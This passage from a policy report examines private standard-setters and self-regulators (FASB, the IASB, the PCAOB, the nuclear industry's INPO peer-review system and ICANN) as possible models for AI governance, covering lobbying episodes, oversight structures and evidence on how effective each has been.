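7. The board later reviews how some major standards have worked. It recently finished such a review of its rules on leases.

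The process can take years, which gives companies plenty of time to organize against a proposal. Francine McKenna, a writer on accounting, told CFO Dive that FASB's standard on revenue took 14 years, while a project that FASB wants done quickly can go "lightning fast".

### Stock options: defeat in 1994, success in 2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price. Under a 1972 rule, the only expense a company recorded was the difference between the shares' market price and the option's fixed price on the day it granted the option. Companies set the two prices equal, so they recorded no expense.

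Suppose a company earns $40 million before counting options. It grants employees two million options to buy shares at today's price of $20, and employees must stay for four years to use them. A pricing model values each option at $8, because the shares may rise. Under the old rule, the company reports a profit of $40 million. If it must record the options' value, it spreads a $16 million expense over four years and reports $36 million this year, ignoring tax. It has the same cash in both cases.

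On June 30, 1993, FASB proposed requiring companies to count employee stock options as an expense. A coalition that included IBM, Apple, McDonald's and the National Venture Capital Association organized letter-writing campaigns against it. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing that October, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Employee Stock Options* (1994). According to a release from his office (1993), Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut said the debate was about "employee ownership, economic growth, and job creation" and called on FASB to withdraw the proposal.

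On May 3, 1994, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution urging FASB to leave the existing treatment alone. Lieberman had proposed it as an amendment to another bill (Amendment 1668 to S. 783, according to the SEC Historical Society). The Senate also voted almost unanimously for a resolution against writing accounting rules by legislation. Beresford (1994), then FASB's chairman, told senators that this resolution had encouraged him and his colleagues.

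That fall Lieberman introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to vote on every new FASB standard, which could have left FASB as little more than an adviser. In December 1994 FASB gave up on making companies record the expense. Its final standard, in 1995, let them disclose it in a note to the accounts instead. FASB wrote in the standard that the dispute had become divisive enough to threaten its relations with some constituents. Very few large companies, Boeing among them, chose to record the expense.

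After Enron, many investors came to see stock options as one reason executives had inflated profits. By early 2004 about 100 companies in the S&P 500 were voluntarily recording options as an expense, according to *FASB, Congress battle over stock options accounting*, and the index's total earnings would have been perhaps 10% lower if every company in it had done so. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) adopted a similar requirement in February 2004, and FASB published a new proposal in March.

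Technology companies went back to Congress. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 to require companies to expense only the options held by their top five executives until someone had studied the economic effects. Treasury & Risk (2004) reported that the Senate was unlikely to take up the bill because many senators opposed it, including Banking Committee chair Richard Shelby. CFO magazine reported that four senators from both parties introduced a resolution defending FASB's independence on the day of the House vote. FASB adopted the standard that December.

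FASB made much the same proposal twice, but it had more allies in 2004. Corporate scandals, voluntary adopters and the IASB's example all helped, and it's hard to say which mattered most. A fee had also replaced the donations that companies could once withhold, but the main threat in 1994 had been legislation, which the fee did not prevent. A committee chairman's refusal to move the bill probably mattered more than the fee.

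The 1994 retreat is also fairly strong evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's demanding test. The final standard moved a long way from the exposure draft toward what companies wanted, and their campaign plausibly caused much of the shift. It is harder to establish where the public interest lay. Opponents argued that the models used to value options were unreliable and that young companies needed options to attract staff. The second argument is about economic policy, however, and does not justify showing investors a higher profit. The shift held for ten years, but the 2004 standard suggests it was less lasting than it first appeared.

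### October 2008: the IASB changes a rule in days

Each country decides what legal force to give the IASB's standards. The European Union endorses them one by one. An advisory group, EFRAG, studies each standard, and a committee of national officials votes on it. The European Parliament and the member states can object before the European Commission writes the standard into EU law. The EU asks whether the standard gives a true and fair view of a company and serves the "European public good", a test broad enough to cover the interests of European banks.

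The EU had already used this power in 2004. After banks objected, the Commission left out two passages when it endorsed the IASB's main standard on financial instruments. One of them concerned how banks account for hedging, and the EU has never adopted it in full.

Under that standard, banks reported assets held for trading at fair value, roughly what they could sell them for, and deducted any fall in price from profit. In the fall of 2008, prices for many securities collapsed. American rules allowed banks to move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, but the IASB's rules did not. European leaders demanded the same treatment for their banks, and the Commission prepared to remove more of the standard if the IASB did not act.

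On October 13, 2008, the IASB voted 11 to 2 to let banks reclassify some assets, after its trustees allowed it to skip public consultation. The European Commission endorsed the change two days later. Banks that acted before November could backdate the reclassification to July 1. A bank with a bond worth $100 million on July 1 and $80 million at the end of September could keep the $20 million decline out of its third-quarter profit, unless it had to record a loss because the borrower was likely to default. Deutsche Bank used the change to avoid recording more than €800 million of losses and reported a small profit for the quarter.

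European banks had a reasonable complaint about the difference from American rules. But nobody outside the board had a formal chance to comment, and backdating let banks choose a past date already knowing how prices had moved since. The IASB had no government to help it resist the EU's threat to strike out the passage. If the EU had done so, European companies would have followed their own version of the standard, and the IASB would have lost some of the comparability that justifies its existence.

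In January 2009 the IASB's parent, now called the IFRS Foundation, set up a Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission. The reference article *IFRS Foundation* describes the Monitoring Board's purpose as giving the trustees a formal link to public authorities. The Monitoring Board approves the appointment of trustees but cannot veto a standard. It makes the trustees more accountable, but the EU can still use endorsement to pressure the IASB.

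### April 2009: FASB has three weeks

American banks also wanted relief from fair-value accounting. In December 2008 an SEC study found that it had not played a meaningful part in that year's bank failures, and recommended against suspending it. The study also called for better rules on recording losses when assets fall in value, so FASB had some reason besides the banks' wishes to revisit the subject.

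On March 12, 2009, Robert Herz, chairman of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), appeared before a House subcommittee. Members of both parties told him to act quickly or Congress would, and Herz said that FASB could produce guidance within three weeks. FASB published proposals on March 17, took comments until April 1 and voted on April 2. All five board members supported guidance that gave banks more room to use their own judgment in valuing an asset when trading in it had fallen sharply. They also voted 3 to 2 to change how banks reported losses on bonds they did not plan to sell.

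Suppose a bank paid $100 million for a bond that is now worth $60 million. The bank expects to lose $10 million to borrower defaults, and the other $30 million of the fall reflects fear among investors. Suppose also that the old rule required the bank to treat the fall as lasting, and that the rest of its business earned $50 million before tax.

| | Old rule | Rule of April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from other business | $50 million | $50 million |
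| Bond loss taken out of profit | $40 million | $10 million |
| Reported profit | $10 million | $40 million |
| Bond loss shown separately, outside profit | None | $30 million |

The new rule quadruples reported profit, although the bond is worth the same. An investor can still find the $30 million, but has to look beyond the profit figure. Banks could argue that the old figure was misleading because the market might recover before they sold. The two dissenters thought the change made banks' results less useful to investors.

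Banks had worked hard to get the hearing. In June 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that 31 financial firms and trade groups had spent $27.6 million in the first quarter of that year lobbying on this rule and other issues. FASB gave way even though its compulsory fee had been in place for six years.

### When legislators carry the industry's pressure

Dealers influenced their regulator, the NASD, from seats on its board and committees. FASB's members have cut their ties to employers, so companies had less influence inside the board and appealed instead to the institutions that could take away its power. Members of Congress took up the companies' case in 1994 and 2009, and European governments took up their banks' case in October 2008.

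Legislators are entitled to overrule a private board. Voters can hold them responsible for a law, and companies may know about real costs that the board has missed. But in these cases legislators got what they wanted without passing a law. The Senate's resolution was only advisory, and in 2009 the subcommittee left FASB to write and defend the new rule. This behavior fits well with Mattli and Büthe's theory that politicians delegate to avoid blame.

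The support fee has since given Congress another way to apply pressure. In 2023 FASB required companies to publish more detail about the income taxes they pay, including payments to any country or state that receives at least 5% of the total. Business groups disliked the rule and investors supported it. *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (Bloomberg Government, July 2025) reported that House Republicans had proposed to bar the SEC from approving FASB's budget unless the board withdrew the rule. The Appropriations Committee argued that the rule did not fit the requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

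FASB kept the rule. The final spending law that November left out the threat, CFO Dive reported. The House committee's next bill, in April 2026, also left it out (Flook and Leddy, 2026, *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts*). FASB's chairman, Richard Jones, would not speculate about withdrawing the rule and said it was already in effect. Timing probably helped FASB, since companies had begun preparing the information. The FAF has since chosen Hillary Salo to become FASB's chair in July 2027 (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*).

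### The IASB's money in 2026

The IASB has no compulsory fee of its own. Its parent foundation relies partly on voluntary contributions from governments and companies, including large accounting firms. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* notes fears that these funders could influence the IASB's standards. According to i-law, the foundation ran a deficit of £1.8 million in 2024 on revenue of £67.6 million.

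Since 2007 the SEC has let foreign companies listed in the United States use IASB standards without also converting their results to American rules. In September 2025 SEC chairman Paul Atkins warned that the SEC might review that decision if the IASB did not get "full, stable funding", as Thomson Reuters reported. Stable funding would make the board more independent of donors, but threatening companies' access to the US market gives the SEC influence over a board that many other countries rely on.

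In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) approved a five-year plan to seek money from every country that uses its standards and from investors and companies that benefit from them. It will draw on reserves in the meantime. It also expects to reduce the IASB from 14 seats to 10, starting in 2028.

The IFRS Foundation has proposed changing its constitution to allow 8 to 12 members on its accounting standards board and to reduce the seats reserved for each of Asia–Oceania, Europe and the Americas from four to two. A standard now needs eight votes on a board of 13 or fewer. The proposal would require a simple majority plus one, so seven votes would be enough on a board of ten. The Foundation argues that the present threshold would let three members out of ten block a standard.

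CPA Australia, an accountants' body, wants the IASB to have at least 12 members and three seats for Asia–Oceania, which it says has 12 of the world's 30 largest capital markets (Umesh, 2026, *CPA Australia opposes plan to reduce IASB membership*). A board with members from fewer regions may find it harder to persuade countries to adopt its standards or pay for them, even though members do not represent their home regions when they vote. Comments on the plan closed on November 16, 2026, and the trustees have not yet settled the final text.

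The seven questions have these answers for the two boards:

| Question | FASB | IASB |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules? | Its own staff and board members | Its own staff and board members |
| Who can veto or rewrite them? | The SEC, which rarely does; Congress can legislate | Each country for itself; the EU decides on each standard |
| Who sits on the board? | Seven full-time members, appointed by the FAF | Up to 14 members, appointed by trustees with regional balance in mind; up to three may be part-time |
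| Who pays? | Public companies through a compulsory fee, plus publishing and investment income | Governments, companies and accounting firms, plus income from publications and licenses |
| What is the sanction? | None of its own; the SEC can act against a company that breaks the standards | None of its own; national regulators enforce the standards |
| What is published? | Drafts, comment letters, board debates and dissents | Drafts, comment letters, board debates and dissents |
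| Who hears appeals? | No formal appeal against a standard; companies can ask FASB, the SEC or Congress to change it | No formal appeal; companies can ask the IASB to change a standard or their government not to adopt it |

### Auditors lose the right to police themselves

A good accounting standard does little for investors if auditors let companies ignore it. Until 2002 American auditors largely supervised themselves. In 1977, under pressure from Congress, the AICPA set up a program in which accounting firms that audited public companies reviewed one another every three years. A Public Oversight Board, whose members came mostly from outside the profession, oversaw the reviews, but the profession funded the board. In 2000 the AICPA section that ran the program refused to pay for special reviews, sought by the SEC, of whether auditors were independent of their clients.

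The best-known failure of peer review among auditors involved Enron. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and Andersen published the favorable result in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. The review had not covered the Enron audit. Reviewers mainly examined a firm's quality controls and a sample of its work, so they could easily miss one bad audit. They also knew that the firm they were reviewing, or another like it, might review them next. The Public Oversight Board voted to disband that same January, after the SEC's chairman had proposed a new system without consulting it.

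The Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House 423 to 3. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that registers auditors of public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects firms and punishes misconduct. The SEC appoints the board's five members, at most two of whom may be accountants, and must approve its rules and budget. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, the SEC can also remove members at will. Each year the PCAOB inspects every firm with more than 100 public clients.

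The auditors' institute was slow to accept its smaller role. In March 2003 it announced that its own board would work with the SEC and the PCAOB to complete new auditing standards for public companies. SEC staff objected that the announcement was misleading, and the next month the PCAOB decided to write the standards itself. Public companies, rather than auditors, funded the PCAOB. Euromoney reported that the largest 1,000 payers would cover 87% of the first fee and that nearly two-thirds of companies would pay $1,000 or less.

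The PCAOB is much harder for auditors to control than peer review was, but more exposed to changes at the SEC. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed from the bill in the Senate. In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% below the previous year's. Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget* (2026) reports that the chairman's pay was cut by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a year of guidance, draft budgets and staff meetings before the approval, and tells the PCAOB to keep looking for savings.

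In June the PCAOB proposed to drop parts of the quality-control rules it had adopted in 2024. One of these would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reported that the board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, and a plan to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm.

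## How did US nuclear operators come to inspect one another through INPO?

Unlike American auditors, who lost the right to police themselves after Enron, US nuclear operators have inspected one another since the early 1980s through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private nonprofit that they fund. INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. It grades each plant in private and relies on chief executives to press one another to improve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down, carries out its own inspections.

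### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and part of its core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. According to Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, the shift supervisor there worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, says industry officials later described each utility of that period as an "island unto itself".

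President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It blamed attitudes at both the utilities and the NRC. Its chapter on the agency, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, argued that the volume of regulations had led companies to concentrate on compliance. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* therefore called for strict public rules and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations and a system for sharing experience between plants.

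INPO already existed when the Kemeny Commission published its report, which mentions the "recently created" institute as a possible vehicle for the program it recommended, although Claims Journal credits the commission with the idea. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) notes that utilities created INPO without federal direction, but they had good reason to expect harsher regulation if they did nothing.

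### How INPO evaluates a plant

In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described INPO's methods in detail because it was considering them as a model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO covered 66 sites with 104 reactors and visited each site every two years.

An inspection team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Nobody could inspect their own employer's plant. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week writing its report, and sometimes another week going over the results with INPO's president.

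Evaluators compare the plant with performance objectives, which are broad statements of what good operation requires. They also watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to aim at ticking boxes. One objective in a 1985 evaluation of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was that managers should monitor and assess the station's activities in order to improve them. According to notes that an executive at the plant's operating company later sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988), the evaluators found that managers did too little day-to-day coaching. They recommended that managers watch operations and maintenance more often and check that staff had fixed known problems. A government inspector looking for broken rules might not have recorded any of this.

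INPO then gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In the 2011 account, about 40% of plants received a 1, another 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

At INPO's annual conference, usually in November, its president takes the chief executives into a private room and reads out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal-fired units.

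The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for nuclear plant owners, covers damage to the plant, decontamination and the cost of lost power. It charges lower premiums for the best plants, and its staff can read the grades at INPO's offices but may not take copies. NEIL expects the owners it insures to be active members of INPO. An owner that left would have to show NEIL how it would get equivalent oversight, and *Changing Business as Usual* reported that none had ever tried. The law doesn't require membership, but a utility would find it very hard to run a reactor without this insurance.

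INPO now continuously monitors data from each plant in addition to making visits. An INPO vice president said in an interview (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) that almost 70% of stations were in the category that needs the least attention. The goal is 90% by 2030. INPO has about 300 staff of its own and another 60 on loan.

### Shared fate

Utilities lend INPO experienced people and let competitors' staff walk through their plants. Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, argued that they do this because one firm's accident would badly hurt all its competitors, which gives each a reason to police the others. This is now often called shared fate. After Three Mile Island, executives saw the worst-run utility as a threat to their own plants, because a second accident could have turned the public against nuclear power altogether, however well other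 companies ran their reactors.

The law also links the utilities' finances. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant owner's insurance, the owners of other reactors must contribute. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it was the main reason the industry founded INPO. Accidents abroad can also affect US utilities, as when the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan halted the revival of nuclear power that many people had expected in the United States.

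A common danger does not by itself make companies cooperate, because each would prefer to let the others pay for safety. Nuclear utilities had unusual advantages in overcoming this problem. William Lee of Duke Power led the effort to found INPO, and the founders gave other utilities an ultimatum to join. Most utilities sold electricity in their own regions, so they lost few customers by helping one another improve. It is much less clear whether AI companies face a common danger of this kind.

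### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and co-owned with other utilities. The plant's record also shows how long determined managers could ignore their peers. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to Philadelphia Electric's board in January 1988.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
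| December 1985 | INPO returns early and rates the plant 5 |
| October 1986 | Another early visit finds some improvement, and the rating rises to 4 |
| March 31, 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO rates the plant 5 again |
| January 11, 1988 | Pate asks the board to hold senior managers accountable and bring in outsiders |

*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC's order. Pate's letter points instead to six engineers from General Electric, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to make its operators more professional. They saw serious misconduct and told management, which did not fix it, so they went to the NRC. Workers later described people sleeping on shift, video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Pate's version is probably more reliable, because he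 had no obvious reason to play down INPO's part.

The oil spill commission also wrote that an INPO rating of 5 triggers a shutdown. Peach Bottom received a 5 after the December 1985 visit, but the NRC didn't close it until more than a year later. By then, INPO had been privately warning Philadelphia Electric for over two years.

Even the shutdown did not quickly change the company's attitude. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a five-person industry panel to advise on a recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. It also told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble lay mostly at the plant rather than at headquarters, which the commissioners did not accept. In October 1987, the chief executive asked INPO's visiting team why it was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganized. In December, another executive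 at first refused to show INPO the records of the company's internal investigation.

In his letter, Pate called the operators' behavior an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and wrote that the company had made them scapegoats for failures at the top. INPO separately asked the company to share the letter with NEIL, the plant's other owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility when he forwarded the letter to the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

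INPO diagnosed the problem correctly from the start, and its criticism helped force out the executives who had resisted it. But the criticism took full effect only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen it.

### What the NRC leaves to INPO

The state relies on INPO most heavily for training. NRC rules require utilities to train their operators and other key staff properly, but INPO runs the system that accredits the training programs. A National Nuclear Accrediting Board draws on 16 to 24 people from the nuclear industry, universities and training programs in other industries, along with NRC nominees. Five of them, including three who do not work for a nuclear utility, decide each case, and programs come up for renewal every six years. The NRC checks each year that the process still meets the intent of its training rule.

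INPO's role in training reactor operators is the part of its work that most resembles delegated private authority. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes a former NRC official who said the agency had delegated some of its authority to INPO, "so to speak". The NRC could take the work back, but it would need many more people who understand such training.

In other areas the two bodies mostly divide the work. The NRC enforces minimum legal requirements, while INPO pushes plants to go beyond them and examines matters the NRC rarely does, such as how a company's headquarters supports its plants. The two meet regularly, and INPO notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

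### The fight to keep INPO's reports secret

INPO shows a plant's assessment only to chief executives and site managers, apart from what it shares with the insurer and the NRC. When a problem at one plant offers useful lessons, INPO shares them with other plants on a private website, without naming the plant where it occurred.

In the 1980s, the Critical Mass Energy Project, represented by lawyers from the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for safety reports that the agency had received from INPO. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nrc*, a summary of the case, explains that INPO had supplied the reports on the condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused, and the group sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Jackson's 1990 order in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* records that INPO joined the case on the NRC's side.

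The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC on August 21, 1992. The judges used the case to reconsider how they treated business information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). Under their new rule, an agency can withhold commercial information that a company volunteered and would not normally publish. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes that INPO had compiled the reports from candid comments by plant employees.

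The main argument for keeping INPO's assessments secret is that secrecy encourages candor. Workers may admit more to a visiting colleague if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and utilities would probably fight harsh grades much more aggressively if investors could see them. But residents near a badly rated plant cannot learn its rating, and independent researchers cannot compare INPO's grades with what later happened at each plant. Secrecy also makes capture very hard to establish, because outsiders cannot check the assessments for signs that INPO was lenient with a member.

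The seven questions have these answers for INPO:

| Question | INPO |
|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules? | INPO's staff, with help from people in the industry |
| Who can veto or rewrite them? | No public agency, though the NRC checks the accreditation of training and sets its own legal requirements |
| Who sits on the board? | Chief executives of nuclear utilities; there are no public governors |
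| Who pays? | Member utilities, according to how many reactors they own |
| What is the sanction? | A bad grade in front of other chief executives, higher insurance costs and, in serious cases, a report to the NRC |
| What is published? | Very little; grades and plant reports stay confidential |
| Who hears appeals? | Nobody outside INPO for a grade; a panel with a non-utility majority decides on training programs |

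INPO does badly by the usual standards of accountability. It has even less outside representation than the NASD had in the early 1990s. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigor, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Devanney makes almost the opposite complaint, that INPO pursues safety without regard to cost. He also argues that the big utilities control it and have little reason to welcome new competitors.

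### Did INPO make plants safer?

The industry's performance improved after 1979. A typical US reactor's capacity factor, its annual output as a share of the maximum possible, rose from about 63% in the 1980s to about 91% by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of what it had been.

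The fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence of improved safety than the rise in output. A reactor shuts down automatically when a problem is serious enough to trip its protective systems, so fewer shutdowns usually mean fewer such problems. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so utilities also have a commercial reason to follow its advice.

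Other changes could explain part of the improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners closed some weak plants. Devanney thinks INPO deserves much of the credit, but he attributes a large part of the rise in capacity factors during the 1980s to demand catching up after the industry had built too many plants. In the 1990s, several states began opening their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners more reason to keep reactors running.

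Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare with its members'. Camacho describes a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model is useful evidence, but its result depends on how well it separates INPO's work from everything else that changed. More direct evidence comes from INPO's first 15 years, when it persuaded some companies to close plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems. A utility loses a lot of money when a reactor is idle, so these companies probably did not agree just to look cooperative.

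The most damaging evidence against the system comes from Davis-Besse, the plant whose earlier experience had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) describes the corrosion as the most serious safety issue at a US commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

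Before the leaks were discovered, inspectors had found cracks in the same kind of nozzle at similar reactors, and the NRC's staff had prepared an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. A task force later concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports the task force's finding that the NRC, FirstEnergy and the industry had all failed to follow up properly on experience at other plants.

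Operators created INPO partly to share that kind of experience. Its grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had marked Davis-Besse down, but its evaluations did not lead anyone to find the corrosion in time. The NRC also missed the corrosion, despite having legal powers that INPO lacked, so the case is a poor argument for relying on the NRC alone.

### An INPO for offshore oil

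On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. That August, Pate and INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the national commission on the spill how nuclear operators police one another. The commission recommended that the oil industry set up a safety institute like INPO to supplement stronger government regulation.

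The commission thought oil companies had enough money and common interest to make this work. The government also had unusual leverage, because it controls access to offshore oil and could require companies to join before they drilled. But the commission insisted on keeping the new body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, which had lobbied against stricter safety rules.

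Oil executives and officials raised difficulties. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, pointed out that drilling companies keep moving to new locations and introducing new technology, whereas nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few designs. Michael Bromwich, the chief offshore regulator, warned that companies might not let competitors' staff see confidential equipment. Executives also wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

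The oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but made it part of the American Petroleum Institute. The industry adopted the idea of outside audits and shared lessons, but not the separation from lobbying that the commission considered essential. INPO, by contrast, does not advocate for nuclear power, and the nuclear industry has a separate organization for that.

Ellis later gave a talk with a subtitle that asked why INPO works and why others cannot replicate it. In the slides, Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, lists four ways in which nuclear power differs from other industries:

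- A single accident transformed the whole industry.
- Utilities are regional and compete less with one another.
- They use essentially identical technology.
- They have few trade secrets to protect.

Ellis adds that medicine, oil refining, and oil and gas exploration had all looked into creating something similar. He had run INPO and might be inclined to think it unique, but the second, third and fourth items closely match the objections that oil executives and regulators raised in 2010.

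### The reactor startups of 2026

Several of Ellis's conditions no longer hold in nuclear power itself. Dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactor, and many have never operated one. They compete for the same investors and customers, and they guard their designs. INPO has had to negotiate nondisclosure agreements with some of them before they would talk.

In April 2026, Camacho asked nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot program about their plans. Only Natura Resources had joined even INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that program as early as 2026, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without answering the question, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not respond. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how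 the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

That worry is reasonable for a company with a small reactor and few staff, since INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants. But a serious accident at a startup's reactor could threaten every plant that a large utility owns, while the startup has much less to lose and benefits from the good reputation that older operators have built.

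By July, three of the startups, Antares, Valar and Aalo, had achieved criticality, meaning that their reactors had sustained a chain reaction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) counted five new designs that did so between June and early November. Reactors in the pilot program operate under Department of Energy authorization rather than an NRC license, and in January INPO had not yet decided what its role in the program would be.

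INPO had one clear success on July 21, when TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join as a full member. TerraPower plans to apply to the NRC for an operating license by March 2028, under rules that will oblige it to meet the training requirement. Other companies may follow when they need insurance, because insurers use INPO's practices to help decide which reactors to cover and what to charge.

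Meanwhile, the NRC is relying more on the industry's own efforts. In March it approved a scaled-back inspection program, Nuclear News reported, and Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections by saying that the industry has a strong safety culture. INPO helped build that culture among the established utilities, but most of the startups in the pilot program have not yet joined INPO.

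## What happened when the US government stopped supervising ICANN?

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that decides which endings, such as .org or .africa, an internet address can have, and sets rules for the companies that sell addresses. No government agency has supervised it since October 1, 2016, when its last contract with the US government lapsed. By contrast, a public regulator can shut down the reactors that INPO inspects. Some people propose ICANN as a model for global AI rules because it works across borders without a treaty.

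### Why the root gives ICANN power

To reach www.example.org, a computer first has to find the site's numerical address. A lookup service, usually the internet provider's, reads the name from right to left. It queries a root server to find which machines hold the records for .org, then queries one of those machines about example.org. All the root servers publish the same file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain (the last part of an address) and the machines that hold its records.

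A registry is the organization that runs a top-level domain, such as .org. If the root zone lost its entry for .org, lookups for about ten million .org names would start to fail as stored copies of the entry expired.

No law requires anyone to use this root. In a comment on CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*, Karl Auerbach, a California lawyer and former ICANN director, recalls exploring rival roots with others about two decades ago and says they can work. But an address that works for only some people is of little use, so nearly everyone has stayed with the same root. A registry needs an entry in that root, and ICANN generally grants one only to a registry that signs its contract. Country-code domains such as .uk are a partial exception, because most of their registries have only loose agreements with ICANN.

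### Eighteen years of US agreements

The internet grew out of US government research, and federal contractors still managed its domain names in the 1990s. In June 1998 the Commerce Department set out how it would step back in a policy statement known as the White Paper (Federal Register, 1998). The White Paper cited weak competition in the sale of names, costly trademark disputes and the growing number of users outside the United States. Burr (1998), a department official, wrote that October that the paper had invited the private sector to form a nonprofit to administer domain name policy. The private sector formed ICANN in response.

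Two sets of agreements followed. One let the department supervise ICANN as an organization. The other was a contract for the functions of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which include updating the root zone.

| Date | Agreement | The US government's part |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | Memorandum of understanding | Supervises ICANN's development |
| February 2000 | First IANA contract | Approves each change to the root zone and can give the work to someone else |
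| 2006 | Joint Project Agreement | Continues the supervision that began with the memorandum |
| September 2009 | Affirmation of Commitments | Gives up that supervision in return for regular reviews by panels drawn mostly from ICANN's own bodies; keeps the IANA contract |
| October 1, 2016 | IANA contract lapses | None in the root zone |

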